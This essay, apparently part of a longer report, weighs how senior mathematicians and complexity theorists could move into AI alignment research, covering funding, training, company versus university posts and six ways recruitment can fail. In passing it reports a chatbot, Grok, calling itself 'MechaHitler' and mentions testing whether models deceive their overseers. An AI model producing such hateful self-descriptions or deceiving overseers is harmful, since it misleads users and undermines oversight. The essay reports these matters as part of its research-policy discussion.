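The physicists who entered biology had four kinds of help: money, training, shared standards and secure posts. Suppose a 50-year-old complexity theorist holds a chair, supervises three doctoral students and a postdoc, and wants to move into alignment. Which of these four kinds of help could they get now?

Senior theorists already have a secure post, which Delbrück and Perutz had to wait for. The university will pay their salary even if their first alignment papers are weak, as the data on scientists who change field suggest they may be. But their students have no such protection. Current students need to finish theses in the old subject, and new students would have to bet that there will be jobs in alignment theory several years from now. The professor can do little about this, even with a two-year grant.

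Money is available, but for too short a time. The Alignment Project would fund a student's work only during the project, so a professor who took on a student for a four-year doctorate would have to find at least two more years of funding. ARIA's seeds can pay for half a professor's time, but only for two years. An arrangement like the Rockefeller Foundation's with Vanderbilt, which paid half of Delbrück's salary in return for half his time, would suit a professor better if it lasted about five years. The professor could spend half their time learning alignment and the other half supervising their existing students.

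Training is the biggest gap. AISI would not pay for it, and the usual fellowships teach research skills that a professor already has. A professor needs to learn the field's problems, how modern networks behave, and which ideas have already failed. Age need not be an obstacle to learning this in a class. Szilard was 49 when he took Delbrück's three-week phage course alongside much younger people. An alignment course for established theorists could be just as short. Participants might train a small network, measure its learning coefficient, run a debate between two models, and end with an open problem. Sydney came closest to this, but its published programme consists mainly of talks and discussions.

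AISI offered some individual teaching. Applicants who reached the shortlist spent about three weeks improving their proposals with one of its researchers, and grantees typically had monthly calls afterwards. This helps someone who already has a project, but a newcomer needs help before they have one.

Shared standards are improving. AISI has published starter problems for complexity theorists, written in their own vocabulary. One is to determine whether Bob, the estimator in prover-estimator debate, needs as much computing power as the existing proof requires, or whether that bound can be lowered. A complexity theorist can start on this immediately and will know when they have solved it.

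It is harder to agree on whether a solution matters. Edmund Lau's *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* recounts two possible worlds that Irving described at the London conference. In "Adversaria", a capable AI system will find and exploit any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant, so a partial solution is dangerous because it creates false confidence. In "Basinland", training only has to get a system close to good behaviour, and further training can bring it the rest of the way, so several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. Irving does not know which world we are in. A theorem that tolerates a few small errors might be valuable in Basinland and nearly worthless in Adversaria, so two competent referees could disagree completely about its importance. Alignment theorists still lack a common way to judge importance, whereas the phage group's members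 could compare results using seven standard viruses.

### A laboratory post or an academic grant?

A senior theorist could also join an AI company, as Barak and Tsimerman did. The table compares a typical such job with a grant held at a university.

| | Post at an AI company | Grant at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500,000 to $1.5 million a year for senior scientists, according to Huxiu | The usual salary, part of which the grant may cover |
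| Computing power | Potentially enough to train large models | Cloud credits, enough for smaller experiments |
| Access to models | The newest models, including their internal workings | Released models; internal workings only if the weights are public |
| Freedom to publish | The company can review or hold back papers | Usually free, but the Alignment Project set rules case by case |
| Independence | The employer sells the systems under study | The funder chooses the broad topic |

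Some problems require more computing power or access to leading models than others. A proof about debate requires no computing power, and much of singular learning theory can be tested on small networks. But a theorist who wants to know whether debate improves the training of a leading model has to work with a company that trains one.

Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, and in 2026 he left AISI to start a nonprofit. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI* (2026). Companies are the easiest place for work that needs their largest training runs or full access to their best models, but he thinks researchers there come to believe this is the only important work, so their safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of approaches. Irving had a reason to favour independent research,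 because he was about to launch an independent organisation, but he was also arguing from experience and against his own earlier opinion.

A company post also puts a theorist near people who can explain why an idea won't work in practice. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how companies train and deploy models. He thought theory was most useful when it made testable predictions and considered how much computing power a method needs. A professor can learn about these practical constraints from a collaborator at a company, but it is harder to do so from a distance.

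University researchers are not completely independent of the companies either. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. An independent panel assessed the full proposals, but AISI allowed some funders to add their own scores. Companies have much less influence through these grants than an employer has, but a theorist planning to criticise one of them should check who would pay for the grant.

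For the professor with three students, taking leave, as Aaronson did, is probably better than choosing a company or a university for good. They can find out which problems matter inside a company, then return to a post where they can publish freely and train students. Before they start, they should settle what they may publish, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

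## What is likely to go wrong when senior theorists are recruited?

A professor who takes leave to join an AI company can return to the university, but has no guarantee of working on safety in the meantime. Aleksander Madry was on leave from MIT when OpenAI moved him from a safety post to research on reasoning. Drift into capabilities research is one of six ways recruiting a senior theorist could fail. Some of the six also happened to the physicists who went into biology, but this drift and the automation of proof are new.

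### Drifting into capabilities research

Madry, whose early research was on algorithms, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 the company took him off it. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported that he would do fundamental work on reasoning, in what looked like a less prominent role. But OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, and Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called his new project very important. Two months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. Even if Madry kept doing safety work, he had moved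 to a subject that soon became a main source of new capabilities.

The same can happen to whole teams. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI, a year after announcing it, and moved some of its members elsewhere in the company. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Companies also redirect eminent scientists who never worked on safety. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), the company reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors within a year. It put Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler on a team improving AI's coding ability, and both later left for Anthropic. A Google vice president replied that the science teams had widened their work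 without changing direction.

Some recruits may never have meant to work on safety. In July 2026 an academic mathematician wrote that top mathematicians, including people who had led research groups for decades, were joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for even five minutes. The mathematician gave no names or numbers, so this is one insider's impression.

Outsiders can't easily tell how common drift is, because people who join companies publish less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used American employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers, and compared those who left universities for industry with those who moved between universities. Three years after the move, the first group was publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected and obtaining about six times as many patents. The change suggests that most of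 these researchers were working on things their employers could sell, although a patent can also protect a safety method.

A recruit who keeps working on safety may still start asking different questions. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports a worry that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach their work.

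An early sign of drift is a change in how the company measures success. If a project began as a test of whether a model deceives its overseers, and its next milestone is a higher score on a programming test, its purpose has changed. A change of department is becoming a less useful sign. In July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Its chief research officer said this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. It may, but it also allows people to drift without changing department.

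An academic at the University of Melbourne who encourages colleagues to take up alignment has a good reply to this worry. Many of those colleagues already publish papers that improve capabilities, so persuading them to do work that serves both alignment and capabilities is an improvement. The argument applies to machine learning researchers but not to number theorists, whose earlier work did nothing to make AI stronger. Recruiters should therefore be more careful about where they send number theorists. A theorist who does join a company should get the research topic in writing and be ready to leave.

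### Solving a clean problem that no longer matters

A theorem needs exact assumptions. When an assumption blocks a proof, changing it is usually easier than finding out whether it holds for real AI systems. After several such changes, the problem may suit the theorist's tools perfectly but not describe any system that anyone will build.

Biology provides complete examples of what can go wrong, including Rashevsky's model cells and the comma-free code, and alignment has the many problems that MIRI left unfinished. The best early sign of trouble is choosing whatever keeps the mathematics simple, a habit that Linderstrøm-Lang noticed in Rashevsky. A funder can check for this habit by reading a theorist's last three papers and asking why each assumption changed.

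Theorists can fairly reply that every useful theory starts by simplifying, and that outsiders often can't tell a good simplification from a bad one. A funder should therefore ask for a test instead of more realism. Before starting, the theorist and an experimenter could agree on a measurement that would show whether an important assumption is wrong. For example, if they measured the stability of real arguments about computer code and found most of them unstable, a debate theorist would know to change the protocol before proving more about it.

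### Going home when the grant ends

A tenured professor can return to their old subject when a grant runs out, much as Morrison and Sigurgeirsson returned to physics after the phage course. It is too early to know whether the Alignment Project's professors will stay in the field, since its projects can last two years. Myers's study of medical grants also leaves open whether targeted money changes researchers' direction for long.

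Companies seem better at keeping people. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left universities for industry were still in industry five years later. Most of those who moved were younger researchers, who had less to go back to than a professor with a chair. Recruiters therefore have to choose between a company, which is more likely to keep a theorist but may change what they work on, and a university grant, which leaves the theorist free to work on alignment or drop it.

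Theorists who return to a university can stay in the field, as Aaronson's alignment group in Texas shows. In the autumn of 2026 he announced a new course on alignment theory, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions in a link to his previous post. His university position let him train students, which OpenAI had not.

Students are also the best early sign of whether a professor will stay in alignment. A professor who takes on a doctoral student in the field during the first year has made a commitment that will outlast the grant. If all the new students are still working on the professor's old subject, the professor probably won't stay. Funders can make the commitment easier to keep by paying for the whole doctorate, even when the professor's own grant is shorter.

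### Following a famous name

In early September 2026 Tsimerman announced that he was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and he asked Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he did not know how worried to be and wanted more people to think seriously about it, "not because I am an expert".

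Gowers was unusually candid, and joining the panel prompted him to study the subject. But donors and students may assume that a panel of famous mathematicians knows which alignment problems matter. They could then follow a weak idea because of who supports it and give less attention to a better idea from somebody less famous. There is no evidence that this has happened at Tsimerman's institute, which is only three months old.

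Nobody seems to have studied what famous recruits do to a young field. The nearest evidence is the study by Azoulay and his colleagues, in which outsiders tended to stay away from a subfield until its star had died. Delbrück's doubts about dormant phages may similarly have discouraged his American colleagues from studying them.

A famous recruit is unlikely to take much money from anyone else, since funders already have more than they can spend well. Experienced alignment researchers' time is scarcer, and if they spend it explaining the basics to celebrities, they have less for beginners. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns of a related loss when companies draw professors and students out of universities. An advisory panel without anyone who has spent several years working on alignment is an early sign of trouble. One remedy is to have famous people make the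 subject respectable and attract applicants, while specialists choose the projects without seeing the applicants' names.

Gowers argues for recruiting mathematicians by calculating that if they could lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, but he wants everyone to help. Gowers's calculation assumes that mathematicians' work makes extinction less likely, which is not guaranteed even when the work is good.

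### Skill without judgement about what helps

Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* describes as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, thinks that solving a safety problem can make the world more dangerous. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is too obscure for them or falls into a blind spot. The argument has four steps:

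1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They may well release it despite a serious problem that they don't understand.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. So work on very legible problems has little value and may do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

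One example from Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

A senior theorist will probably prefer legible problems, because they are easier to state exactly and other people can judge the answers. Debate could fit Dai's argument. If a company is holding back a system because people can't check its answers, a good debate protocol might lead the company to release it despite other faults that nobody in charge has understood. Theorists who join companies may have even less choice. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* thinks that alignment work there is "almost by definition" work on legible problems.

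Several of Dai's readers rejected the first step of the argument. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument would still apply to any problems that do delay a release. With that limit the argument is still valid, but it may apply to few cases, depending on how often companies hold back a model for safety reasons.

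Other replies accept that leaders sometimes wait. One, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve legible problems first to learn what they need for less legible ones. Another reader argued that the best time to work on a danger is when it has become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. This reader doubted that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was poor, and argued that if good people refused to work on the document, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with worse instructions.

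Dai's advice is also hard to follow. Another reader noted that if hardly anyone understands a problem, hardly anyone can tell whether the person working on it is making progress. Rashevsky could have defended thirty years of unused models by saying that biologists did not understand his problems. Academics also have to satisfy their employers. In *Why do you think this work has less value*, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative told Dai that the job required some legible research that other people found useful.

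Experienced researchers can show poor judgement too. Dai was amazed that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades of work on AI risk. A reader replied that Buck Shlegeris, an experienced safety researcher, had made essentially the same point in a 2023 talk. Either way, experienced researchers still disagree about whether some of the field's main projects do more good than harm, so a newcomer can't just defer to them.

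A recruit who can't say what anyone would do differently if the project succeeded has probably not thought about any of this. Before the work starts, recruiters could ask for a one-page answer that covers whether success would lead a company to release something sooner, and show it to somebody who disagrees with the project.

### When AI can find the proofs

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory since the 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in an n × n table, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms of the determinant have a minus sign. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at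 least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

Chen, Li and Xun used this kind of mathematics to improve debate. A recruiter who hires a complexity theorist for their ability to find difficult proofs is paying for something that AI companies can now produce in large quantities. Even a theorist who needs only a year to learn about alignment will start work when provers are much better than they are today.

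The usual reply is that people will still have to choose the definitions and questions. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to keep formulating and ranking questions even if AI hardly needs their help with research, though they admit that AI may eventually do this better. They also name AI safety as a promising source of work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject instead of what will happen to it. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, writes that the last stronghold of human mathematicians is imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting.

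Theorists' role in judging which questions are worth asking is safer in pure mathematics than in alignment. A question in pure mathematics can be worth asking because mathematicians care about it, but an alignment question has to bear on real AI systems. If AI becomes better than theorists at judging whether it does, they can't keep that role by insisting on their own taste. AI has already started on this work, as Levine's collection of open problems shows.

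For now, AI that proves results quickly may make a good theorist more useful. Etingof and Gerovitch report that AI can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. A theorist who once spent a year working out the consequences of one definition could try several definitions in a week and discard those that lead to absurd results. Theorists could also search much faster for errors like the faulty definition of stability in prover-estimator debate. As Aaronson points out, somebody still has to understand the results, or trust AI to understand and apply them too.

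In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, written before the proofs of 2026, Barak doubted that an "AI scientist" would solve safety for us. He compared safety with aviation, where cutting the death rate per kilometre by a factor of about a hundred took fifty years. If safety depends mostly on experience with real systems, neither human theorists nor AI that proves theorems will achieve it quickly.

A recruiter can test how exposed a theorist is to being replaced by AI by giving an AI system the main statement from the theorist's latest paper, without the proof. If the system proves it in an afternoon, the theorist's contribution was the statement, and the recruiter should ask how good it is. Senior theorists may do better on this test than brilliant younger ones, because many have spent decades choosing problems for students. But they learned to choose problems in subjects where the problems didn't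 have to apply to neural networks.

### Which failures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the six by how well the evidence supports them.

| Rank | Failure | Evidence | Precedent in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clean problem loses its link to real systems | Complete cases in biology, and part of MIRI's programme | Rashevsky's cells, the comma-free code |
| 2 | AI takes over the recruit's main skill | AI already proves central theorems; the effect on recruits is a forecast | None |
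| 3 | The recruit drifts into capabilities research | Known reassignments, but no figures on how often it happens | None |
| 4 | The recruit goes home | Individual cases, not all of them harmful; nothing yet on recent alignment grants | Morrison and Sigurgeirsson |
| 5 | A famous name distorts the field | Studies of established stars, none of famous recruits | Delbrück's doubts about dormant phages |
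| 6 | The recruit lacks judgement about what helps | An argument with a disputed first step | Partial: physicists in the biophysics boom had techniques but no question |

The main harm from the biophysicists' poor judgement was wasted money, but Dai worries that skilled work on the wrong alignment problem could bring dangerous systems into use sooner.

Ranking these failures by possible harm would change their order. A professor who proves irrelevant theorems or returns to their old field costs a funder one grant, but a very able theorist who drifts into capabilities research could leave everyone else less time to solve alignment. A recruiter could reasonably worry most about that drift, even though there is better evidence for two of the other failures.
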